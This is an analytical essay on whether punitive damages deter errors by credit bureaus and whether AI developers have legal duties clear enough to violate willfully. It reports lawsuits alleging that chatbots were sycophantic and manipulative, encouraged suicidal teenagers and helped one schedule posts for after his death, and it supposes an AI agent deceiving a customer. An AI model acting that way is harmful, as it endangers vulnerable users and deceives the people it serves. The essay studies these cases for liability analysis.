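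Something more specific to credit reporting probably changed in 2025. Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, most of which concern credit reports, rose 89.1 percent that year. People may have had more errors to sue over, or they may have become more willing to dispute what was in their files. We can't tell which from one year's figures.

Johnston's study of class actions gives reason to doubt that lawyers choose cases by how much harm a company did. Lawyers can be very likely to win a case over a trivial violation, such as printing a card's expiration date on a receipt. Fee-shifting rewards lawyers for finding violations they can prove, so its benefit depends on whether the rule the company broke was worth enforcing.

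## Whether the threat has made credit reports more accurate

Punitive damages, fixed sums and fee-shifting all make violations more expensive, but that doesn't prove they make credit reports more accurate. The best evidence would compare error rates before and after a change in liability, or between similar companies or places that face different threats, but very little of it exists.

Congress and the courts have changed the threat several times. In 1996 consumers gained the fixed sum, and banks and debt collectors became liable. In 2003 Congress took away the right to sue over missing adverse action notices. In 2007 the Supreme Court settled what counts as willful in *Safeco*. A researcher could have counted errors or missing notices before and after any of these dates. But according to the FTC, the first major study of accuracy to involve consumers, lenders and bureaus together came in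 2012, so there is no comparable earlier figure.

Comparing regions is also difficult. Courts in some regions are friendlier to consumers than others, but the big bureaus run national systems. If a ruling in California led Equifax to improve its matching, people in Maine would probably benefit too, so comparing the two states would show no difference.

### How many people have errors in their reports

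For the 2012 study, the FTC's researchers recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. Each participant worked with a trained assistant to check their reports from the three bureaus for errors that could affect their credit standing. The researchers encouraged anyone who found an error to dispute it, then pulled the reports again to see what had changed.

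Mithal, an FTC official, described the results to a Senate subcommittee. Of the 1,001 participants, 262 disputed at least one entry, and the bureaus changed the reports of 206 of them, or 21 percent of the whole sample. Credit scores changed for 129 people. About 5 percent of participants moved into a better risk category, which would probably have meant a cheaper car loan or mortgage. Only one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

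The researchers treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report after the dispute. This method can overcount errors, because a bureau must delete any entry it can't verify, and some of the deleted entries were probably true ones that a lender didn't bother to confirm. It can also undercount them, because the researchers treated an entry as accurate if the bureau wrongly rejected a dispute about it. Poor investigation of disputes is one of the main things consumers sue over. Fifty-six people disputed an entry and got no change. If all of them were right, the share of people with an error was 26 percent instead of 21.

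Later American surveys found higher error rates but used weaker methods. In 2021 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit consumer organization, asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and 5,858 did. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Credit Bureau Mistakes Still a Problem, New Survey Shows*, 34 percent found at least one error and 11 percent reported a serious one in their account information. Consumer Reports repeated the survey in 2024 with WorkMoney, a nonprofit that helps people lower their living costs. About 4,300 people tried to check their reports, but only 3,200 could get them, according to Money Talks News' *Credit report errors are more common than you might think*. Of those who got their reports, 44 percent found an error.

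Nobody checked whether the volunteers were right, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. If 20 percent of the public has an error, and those people are twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, a third of the volunteers will have an error, which is close to the 2021 result. Consumer Reports acknowledged that neither sample was nationally representative. Many of the errors were minor, such as a misspelled name or an old address.

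| Study | People who checked | Any error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2012 | 1,001, matched to the public | 21% (confirmed by a change) | 5% (better risk category once corrected) |
| Consumer Reports, 2021 | 5,858 volunteers | 34% | 11% |
| Consumer Reports, 2024 | About 3,200 volunteers | 44% | 27% |

The last column suggests that serious errors more than doubled in three years, but only if the 27 percent is a share of everyone who checked their reports. The introduction to Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* describes it that way, but the list of findings can be read as giving a share of those who found an error. In that case, about 12 percent of those who checked found a serious error, almost the same as in 2021. The first reading is more likely because the press release also supports it, but a change in who volunteered could explain the increase.

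The Consumer Reports surveys and the FTC's study measure different things and their figures aren't close, although the National Consumer Law Center and its allies told Congress that they show "similar percentages." The surveys and the study all suggest that errors are common, after four or five decades in which consumers could seek punitive damages.

Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread* describes a representative British survey of 4,193 people in July 2024. A quarter of them had checked their credit report in the past five years, and 32 percent of those had found a mistake. British courts rarely award punitive damages, so if the threat of them made a large difference, one might expect British reports to be much worse than American ones, but the British figure is about the same as the American one for 2021. This is very weak evidence that the threat does little, because the British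 survey asked about mistakes over five years and the two countries differ in their regulators, their data and how often people check.

### What complaints measure

Complaints about credit reporting to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which advocates also cite, probably don't track the number of errors. The National Consumer Law Center counted 978,000 complaints in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 2.7 million in 2024 and 5.8 million in 2025. Errors are unlikely to have increased sixfold in those three years, because roughly one person in five already had an error in 2012.

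Complaints also outnumber the people who make them, because someone with a wrong entry can complain about all three bureaus and the lender in one session, which counts as four complaints. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaus, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). If everyone had complained once about each bureau, that would be 1.7 million people. The FTC's study implies that more than 40 million Americans have errors in their credit reports, so most of them evidently don't complain to the CFPB. Complaints could therefore rise a great deal without any increase in errors, because more people learned how to complain.

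Credit repair firms are another reason for the growth. They charge people to challenge negative entries, and some challenge true ones because bureaus must delete entries they don't verify. The CFPB also blames social media personalities who give credit advice, and AI tools that make complaints easier to write. Bureaus use software to reject batches of complaints that share the same phrases, but as Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes, consumers can now ask ChatGPT to draft complaints.

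It isn't clear how many complaints are illegitimate. In 2025 companies sent back about 470,000 complaints of all kinds because they suspected the consumer of fraud, but a single bureau sent back more than 90 percent of these. Either that bureau received nearly all the fraudulent complaints, or it suspected fraud much more readily than the others did.

The bureaus and their critics disagree even on simpler facts, such as whether consumers tried to fix an error with the bureau before complaining. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares consumers' answers with the bureaus'. About 90 percent of people who complained about errors said they had already tried. Experian agreed in about 90 percent of cases, Equifax in about 37 percent and TransUnion in about 30 percent. The three companies receive similar complaints, so the gap probably reflects how they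 keep records more than how consumers behave.

### Equifax's coding error

Equifax's $100 million settlement arose from a software mistake. On March 17, 2022, Equifax put test code into a live system that calculates credit scores. The code made some scoring models use a fixed date instead of the current one when calculating, for example, whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Equifax corrected the code on April 8. By its own analysis, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB (2025) concluded that Equifax had violated the accuracy rule by updating its code without adequate procedures.

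Equifax made a second coding error that month, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. It fixed the code in April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

Consumers who sued over the wrong scores alleged that Equifax was reckless to rely on outdated systems and inadequate testing, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026). Alleging recklessness let them seek fixed damages for the whole class, which mattered because few people know why a lender charged them a higher rate. Equifax denies breaking the law, and the judge will consider final approval of the settlement in January 2027.

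Equifax will not get back any money that class members don't claim, so it pays the full amount however few people file. For deterrence, that matters more than who receives the money. The settlement would cover all the harm if the 600,000 people whose scores fell by 10 points or more lost an average of about $167 each. Nobody has published an estimate of their losses, but this is one of the few credit reporting cases in which a company may be paying for most of the harm it did.

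The private settlement is about six times what three regulators collected combined. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, and that penalty also covered years of poor dispute handling. New York settled for $725,000. Pennsylvania settled for $485,000, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) reported.

The threat of private suits did not prevent the error, and it is hard to tell whether the threat has made another error less likely. Equifax told Manins that since 2022 it has largely completed a $3 billion overhaul of its technology and security. The settlement can't have caused the overhaul, which was mostly finished when Equifax agreed to pay. The prospect of liability might have contributed, but so might the 2017 data breach and the ordinary need to replace old systems.

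Equifax responded faster to the lenders and insurers that buy its scores. In the summer of 2022, it told them about the error and offered to reimburse them if they gave people the rates they should have had, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. Dozens accepted the offer, which came about four years before the class action settled. Equifax may have wanted to reduce its legal exposure, but it also had good commercial reasons to repair its relationship with these customers.

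### Private suits and regulators

Private suits produced most of the money in the Equifax case, but regulators obtained more specific changes. In the class action, Judge Leigh Martin May struck the consumers' request for an injunction that would have ordered Equifax to change its procedures (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, 2023). New York's settlement required Equifax to update its policies for changing code, improve its training, and review error reports from its customers at least once a week (Orrick, *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA*, 2025).

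The CFPB's order goes much further into how Equifax handles disputes. The agency found that the company sometimes ignored documents consumers sent, accepted lenders' answers that contradicted its own information, and let deleted errors return to people's files. Equifax must now build an online system that lets people identify the exact entry they dispute, submit evidence and track the result. The company must also check whether a lender's response makes sense before adopting it. A company facing only a damages award could decide that paying it is cheaper than making these changes.

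Consumers can sometimes obtain changes through settlements. In 2008 the three big bureaus settled part of a California class action, *White v. Experian*, by agreeing to presume that bankruptcy had wiped out certain old debts instead of waiting for each lender to report it. That is probably the clearest case of a private suit improving the accuracy of credit reports. TransUnion was slower to change its sanctions alerts after losing to Sandra Cortez, and a warning from the Treasury may have prompted some of those changes. State attorneys general brought about another important change, TransUnion's removal of most civil judgments from its credit reports.

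Regulators, however, bring far fewer cases than consumers, who filed thousands of suits in 2025 alone. Mithal counted just over 30 FTC actions under the Act in the decade to 2013, and ProPublica (2026) found a dozen by the CFPB against consumer reporting companies since 2015. But some of the regulators' cases enforced duties that consumers cannot enforce themselves. In 2012, for example, the FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Asset Acceptance, a debt buyer accused of supplying information it had reason to believe was false and of breaking debt collection law.

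Events in 2025 come close to testing what happens when a regulator withdraws and private liability stays the same. The CFPB's new leadership froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including one against TransUnion. ProPublica then examined how often each bureau resolved complaints in the consumer's favor, usually by changing the report. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 2024 to less than 1 percent in 2025, and TransUnion's roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had agreed to a CFPB order days before the change of administration, showed no similar drop.

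The increase in questionable complaints could explain part of this. Complaints about credit reporting roughly doubled in 2025, so if all the extra ones were baseless, a bureau's rate would halve without any change in how it treated valid complaints. That would account for TransUnion's decline, but not for the drop of about 95 percent in Experian's rate. TransUnion says it also changed how it handles complaints from third parties. Equifax received a similar increase in complaints and kept its rate up.

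The comparison involves only three companies, and it measures changes to reports, not accuracy. A bureau that granted every baseless complaint would have a high rate of changes but would delete a lot of true information. Equifax's order also doesn't specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB. Still, the most natural reading is that Experian had been making an effort partly because of the regulator, and that the threat of private suits was not enough to sustain that effort. The bureaus generally treat these complaints as disputes, so mishandling one can lead to a suit, and suits under the Act became more common that year.

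Private suits may be partly replacing the CFPB. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica that her credit score fell by about 85 points because of her former husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed it with the bureaus twice, complained to the CFPB in June 2025, and sent another dispute in December. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. If many people did the same, the CFPB's retreat would help explain the growth in lawsuits.

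Low spending on investigations also suggests that the threat is limited. In 2021, 171 TransUnion workers responded to disputes covering 38 million entries. That is about 222,000 entries per worker, or more than 100 an hour in a normal working year. Most disputes must have received an automated check or almost no human attention. TransUnion says it has since hired more people but won't say how many.

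### Punitive damages in other industries

Credit reporting offers little direct evidence, so research on other industries could help. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* (1998), the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared American states that allow punitive damages with the few that generally don't, using measures such as toxic chemical accidents and insurance premiums. He found no sign that the states with punitive damages were safer, and concluded that the awards impose costs without deterring harm.

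Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor who studied jury awards, disputed this in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998). Punitive awards are rare even where the law allows them, so their effect could be real but too small for a comparison of states to detect. Suppose punitive damages add 5 percent to what companies expect to pay for accidents, and so prevent 1 percent of accidents. Differences in industry, weather and record-keeping between states would easily hide a change of that size. National companies also tend to use the same designs and procedures everywhere, which spreads any benefit to states without punitive damages.

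Eisenberg's objection is good, but it supports only a modest claim, because a very large effect would have been easier to detect, at least for local businesses such as hospitals and small factories.

Later research on liability in general is mixed. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, 2007) found fewer accidental deaths in states that made punitive damages harder to prove, possibly because lower liability makes medicines and doctors cheaper. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries to hospital patients gradually became more common in five states after they capped damages for pain and suffering. Those caps limited compensation rather than punishment, so the study is better evidence that liability deters than that punitive damages do.

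Liability should matter more for credit bureaus than for most companies in these studies, because a person with a wrong credit report can't switch to another bureau. A hospital that injures patients, by contrast, may lose business.

### Why continuing errors don't refute deterrence

The FTC's study found that about one person in five has an error, but it doesn't show whether the threat of punitive damages has made reports more accurate, because nobody knows what the figure would be without the threat. If 30 percent of people would otherwise have errors, liability has prevented about a third of them, but if the figure would be 21 percent anyway, it has prevented none.

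Even perfect deterrence would leave some errors, because a false report doesn't always mean that someone broke the Act, let alone willfully. To judge deterrence, we would need to know how many errors result from procedures that a court would call reckless, and none of the accuracy studies measured this.

The bureaus' customers also care about accuracy, but their interests differ from consumers'. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on one that isn't. A loose rule for matching debts to people identifies one more borrower who would default, but wrongly assigns someone else's bad debts to nine reliable people. The lender avoids a $10,000 loss and gives up $9,000 in profit, so it prefers the loose rule. The nine people can't get a loan, and neither the lender nor the bureau has to compensate them unless the law requires it.

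For this reason, credit reports would probably be less accurate with no liability at all. That supports a weak version of the first premise, that liability of some kind deters false reports. It doesn't show how much punitive damages add to the deterrent effect of compensation, fixed sums and regulators. The documented improvements mostly followed specific orders, official warnings or negotiated changes, and none can be traced to a punitive award alone.

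A law like H.R. 5775 would provide a better test. If Congress abolished punitive damages, researchers could repeat the FTC's study just before the change and again a few years later. They would need many more participants than the roughly 1,000 in the FTC's study. With samples of that size, a rise in the error rate from 21 to 24 percent could easily be chance, although it would mean errors in the reports of several million more people. The bill would also cap lawyers' fees and class awards, so even a large study could not separate the effect of abolishing punitive damages from the effects of the caps unless Congress made the changes at different times.

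## Whether AI developers have duties clear enough to violate willfully

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company risks punitive damages only for breaking a duty that Congress wrote down. People injured by an AI system seem to have no comparable federal law to sue under. Most rely on state tort law, under which a company must pay for harm caused by its carelessness or defective products. Tort law also allows punitive damages, but the plaintiff must prove a different and usually worse kind of fault than a reckless violation of a statute.

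### Malice and conscious disregard

Many of the suits against AI companies are in California, where Civil Code section 3294 requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages to prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This is a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. Malice includes "despicable conduct" by a defendant who consciously disregards other people's safety, even if the defendant didn't wish to hurt anyone. California's jury instructions define despicable conduct as "so vile, base, or contemptible" that reasonable people would despise it.

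If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or "managing agent" (roughly, someone with real authority over company policy) must also be at fault. If an engineer sees an alarming test result and tells nobody senior, the company may owe compensation, but probably not punitive damages.

Plaintiffs can trace a written policy to senior staff more easily than they can trace a chatbot's statement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) mentions that Meta's internal chatbot rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A family suing over such a conversation would still have to show who approved the rule, but the company could hardly claim that it didn't expect the behavior.

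| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | California tort law |
|---|---|---|
| What the company disregarded | The risk of breaking the Act | A danger to people's rights or safety |
| Whether it must have known | No, an obvious risk is enough | Yes |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Whose fault counts | No requirement of senior staff | An officer, director or managing agent |
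| Whether unclear law protects it | Yes, if its reading was reasonable | Not by itself |

Some states allow punitive damages for recklessness, while California requires conscious disregard. California's rule is harder on plaintiffs in every row of the table but the last. *Safeco* protects a credit bureau that reasonably misread the law, because the bureau lacked fair warning. In a tort case, the company's own knowledge of the danger supplies the warning. A developer that knows its chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to kill themselves can't defend itself by arguing that no regulation mentions the problem.

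It is hard to prove that a developer knew of a specific danger. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks malice or recklessness "is unlikely to be provable in most cases of AI harm". Developers often know that a model could go wrong without knowing how, and a vague worry is much weaker evidence than a specific warning.

The problem is worse for AI agents, which act with little supervision. A court might treat an agent like an employee and make the company pay compensation for any harm the agent causes. But in California an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if managers authorized or approved it, knowingly hired someone unfit, or were themselves at fault. If an agent deceives a customer in a way nobody at the company foresaw, the customer could probably recover only compensation.

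### The chatbot death suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with its chatbots. She and other parents also sued Google, accusing it of knowingly providing computing power and investment despite the risks, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided what the companies had known.

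The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the Raines can prove that senior staff made this choice and understood the danger, they have a much better claim to punitive damages than if OpenAI merely failed to think of a safeguard. An amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI once instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, then told it to continue them.

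Seven more suits followed in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings" that it was sycophantic and manipulative. These are allegations, and their weight depends on what the warnings said. A memo predicting that the model would encourage suicidal users would be far stronger evidence of a known danger than one predicting that it would agree with users too readily.

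Some of the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of assisting suicide. The duty not to help someone kill themselves is among the clearest in law, but the crime requires a deliberate act. The complaint over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23, tries to meet that requirement by alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide by design, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A jury would have to infer a company's intention from how it built and trained its software, which is difficult even when the conversations are shocking.

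In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI together before one judge in San Francisco. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the families lose their strict liability claims but can still sue for negligence. Either way, they have to prove malice to get punitive damages.

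One of the later cases may be easier to prove. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. According to his father's lawsuit, he told ChatGPT he was thinking of suicide and asked it to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it complied. By then, OpenAI could not plausibly claim it had not been warned about suicidal teenagers. TransUnion had also been warned by the time Sergio Ramirez sued over its terrorist alerts, but its warning was an appeals court ruling against it, while OpenAI had faced only accusations. OpenAI announced plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, which shows it knew of the problem but also makes it harder to argue that it didn't care.

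In California, bereaved families can get punitive damages for their own loss only if the death was a homicide and the defendant has been convicted of a felony for it. The estate can seek punitive damages in a separate "survival" claim for what the person suffered before death. But compensation for that claim may be small compared with the family's loss, which would also limit the punitive damages.

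No jury seems to have reached a verdict in a chatbot death case, and the rulings so far are mostly procedural. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. The judge doubted that parallel state cases would resolve everything. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts agree that developers have no such duty, what a developer knew won't matter in these cases.

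### Where a clear duty could come from

Legislators have begun to write duties for AI developers, and companies have made promises of their own.

| Source | What it asks of developers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | State attorney general |
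| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents | European Commission |
| EU product liability directive, from December 9, 2026 | Compensate people whom a defective product harms | Injured people |
| AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill | Design AI products with reasonable care and warn of dangers | Federal and state officials, injured people |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Nobody directly, because it is voluntary |

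The reporting deadlines in California and New York come closest to the precision of the rule on card receipts. It is easy to determine whether a developer reported an incident within 15 days, although the developer might reasonably dispute whether it was a "critical safety incident" at all. But a late report rarely injures anyone. Releasing a dangerous model can, and neither law specifies which models are too dangerous to release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Even the ban would have set an open standard, like the credit bureaus' duty to use reasonable procedures.

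SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so how clear the duty is depends on how the company writes the framework. A developer that promises not to release any model that scores above 20 percent on a particular test of biological weapons knowledge could not claim to have misunderstood that promise. But a promise to withhold a model "unless safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk" can reasonably be read to permit almost any release. Legal penalties therefore give companies a reason to write vague promises.

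Neither state law would do much to help families like the Raines. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under it. A separate California law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue, but it covers a much narrower set of products.

Even if a safety law gives injured people no right to sue, they can sometimes use a violation of it as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary tort case, under a doctrine called negligence per se. Four of the first eight plaintiffs in the San Francisco proceedings relied on this doctrine, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). But the injury generally has to be the kind the law was meant to prevent. Someone hurt in a cyberattack that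 killed 60 people might be able to rely on SB 53, but the parents of one suicidal teenager probably couldn't.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can fine developers who violate these duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. A voluntary code of practice explains the duties in more detail, which makes it harder for a company to say it didn't know what regulators expected.

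The EU's product liability directive avoids the problem of unclear duties because it imposes strict liability and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so the AI Act's duties may matter in private suits too. The directive provides only compensation, so a developer that released a product it knew to be dangerous would owe its victims the same as one that had made an honest mistake.

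The AI LEAD Act would bring something similar to the United States by classing AI systems as products and letting injured people sue in federal court. The main duty it would impose is reasonable care, and courts would need years of cases to make that duty specific. Like the credit reporting bill, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

The White House Accord may indirectly produce more specific duties. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Victims cannot sue a company simply for ignoring a voluntary standard, but courts often judge care partly by industry practice, so a standard that six leading developers have accepted could become a benchmark. If an auditor warns a company's directors in writing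 that its controls fall short and they do nothing, a plaintiff has evidence that senior people knew.

Companies can also create duties by what they tell the public. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The duty not to mislead customers is old and fairly clear, and an intentional lie about a known danger can count as fraud under California's punitive damages rule. But a company can avoid this liability by saying less, without making its products safer.

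A judge can set a much more exact duty for a single case. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until at least May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was unambiguous, but it covered only one user for a little over three weeks.

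### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In November 2025 the White House drafted an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025). President Trump signed such an order the next month. An executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress does not appear to have passed such an act.

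States have continued to legislate in the meantime. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, and its new rules on automated decisions take effect in January 2027. If Congress preempts state AI laws, companies' liability will depend heavily on whether it also blocks ordinary tort claims. A law that displaced only SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remove the clearest written duties but leave companies exposed to punitive damages for dangers they knew about.

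### Three developers

Suppose three companies each release a chatbot that answers medical questions, and each chatbot recommends a dose that kills someone.

Company A's safety team found before release that the chatbot recommended dangerous doses in 40 of 1,000 test conversations. The chief executive read the team's report and released the chatbot anyway to meet a deadline. This is close to the strongest case for punitive damages a plaintiff could have in California, because a senior person knew of a specific danger. Company A's best defense would be that the executive honestly believed a late fix had solved the problem. If the law had required the chatbot to pass that test before release, releasing it would also have been a willful violation under the *Safeco* standard.

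Company B never tested its medical chatbot on questions about doses. Its conduct might be reckless under a law like the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since the risk that an untested medical chatbot will give dangerous advice is obvious. California's rule is harder to satisfy, because the plaintiff must prove that senior staff were aware of the danger and chose not to investigate it. Company B's senior staff surely knew that chatbots make mistakes. Whether that knowledge amounts to conscious disregard would depend on the jury and on what they had written to each other.

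Company C ran every test that regulators and the industry recommended, published the results, and still missed a rare drug interaction. It would almost certainly not owe punitive damages, but it might owe compensation. Following the rules is usually evidence of care but not a complete defense, and under strict liability the company's care would not matter.

Making company C pay compensation can still be useful, because it gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no rule covers. Weil makes this argument for strict liability. A negligence standard requires developers to adopt only well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. Punishing company C would add little, because it had no warning it could have acted on.

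### The incentive not to test

Company B was at least as careless as company A, but it has a better chance of avoiding punitive damages. Critics of knowledge-based punishment object that it rewards companies for not finding out whether their models are dangerous. If a company tests a model and finds that it is dangerous, the result can later become evidence against the company.

The objection is only partly right. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of having a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model would do $200 million of harm, but only a quarter of that would reach court, so the developer would pay $50 million. A test that reliably finds the flaw costs $1 million.

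If the flaw costs $20 million to repair, testing and repairing costs an average of $3 million, while skipping the test costs an average of $5 million. The developer therefore tests, and punitive damages for knowingly releasing a flawed model don't discourage it from testing, because it plans to repair any flaw it finds. If the repair costs $80 million, testing and repairing costs an average of $9 million, so the developer skips the test. Punitive damages for a knowing release can't change that decision, because a developer that doesn't test won't know about the flaw. But the repair is worth making, because it would prevent $200 million of harm.

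Now suppose the law requires the test, and a developer that skips it owes $100 million in punitive damages if the model turns out to be flawed. Skipping the test then costs an average of $15 million. If releasing a model after a failed test costs at least as much, testing and repairing is the cheapest choice. The main reply to the objection is therefore that a duty to test, with a penalty for ignoring it, prevents a company from protecting itself by staying ignorant. A duty to report the results also makes them harder to hide.

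Current law only partly provides duties clear enough for an AI developer to violate willfully. The EU AI Act requires testing, but only of the most capable models and mainly for large-scale dangers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it assesses catastrophic risks and to follow what it published, but the developer chooses the tests. Neither law clearly requires a developer to check how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager over several months of conversation.

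A duty to test also doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous results. A thorough developer might record 50 possible dangers, 49 of them false alarms. After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyer will show the jury the real one, which will look obvious in hindsight. A company that ran only the required tests will have fewer recorded warnings. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the company responded sensibly to the whole set of warnings, as the First Circuit did in considering RentGrow's tenant reports.

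Weil would remove the problem by allowing punitive damages in some cases without proof of malice or recklessness. Ignorance would not protect a company in those cases. But this gives up the principle that punishment requires fair warning, and a company like C could face punitive damages for a danger that nobody had foreseen. Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to allow punitive awards that are many times the compensation awarded.

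Safe-harbor proposals instead reward companies for following specified practices. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. It would not protect reckless or willful misconduct. California's SB 813 would have given developers a defense in injury cases if an approved private organization had certified them.

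A safe harbor lets companies know in advance what precautions are enough, which a duty of reasonable care does not. But companies may then take only those precautions. If a developer can escape all liability by publishing a document, it has little reason to look for risks that the document doesn't mention. It might be better to protect developers that pass specified tests and audits from punitive damages but not from compensatory damages. Company C would still pay for the death, and company B would have a strong reason to start testing.

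### How jurors might assign fault

Even when the duty is clear, a jury has to blame the company rather than the software or the person using it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. Each considered two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last round, participants learned some of the legal rules for converting fault into damages, and used a calculator to see what each party would pay as they changed the percentages.

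About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often moved some of its share to the victim or the user. One or both of those shares rose in 73 percent of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI. That figure depends on the debatable assumption that the company should take on the AI's whole share. If the AI's share is instead divided in proportion to everyone else's, the victim or user still got more than expected in 27 percent of cases.

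Two participants first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55 percent. The other cut the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's and the user's. If the loss were $100,000 and each party paid only for its own fault, the company would owe $55,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second. Punitive damages at four times those amounts would be $220,000 and $120,000.

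Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users should be jointly liable, so that the victim can collect from whichever of them can pay. Under the second participant's verdict, the victim could collect $75,000 from the company, losing only the 25 percent that was the victim's own fault. The researchers found little sign that jurors would invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, as critics might worry. After learning about rules with a sharp threshold, participants moved a party across the threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Pooling all the rules, the researchers estimated a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favor, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 7.6 points.

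One participant raised a company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, just enough to make the company liable for the user's part as well. To do so, the participant assumed the company had made a promise that the case description never mentioned. Real jurors deliberate together and hear from lawyers, which could make such adjustments more or less common.

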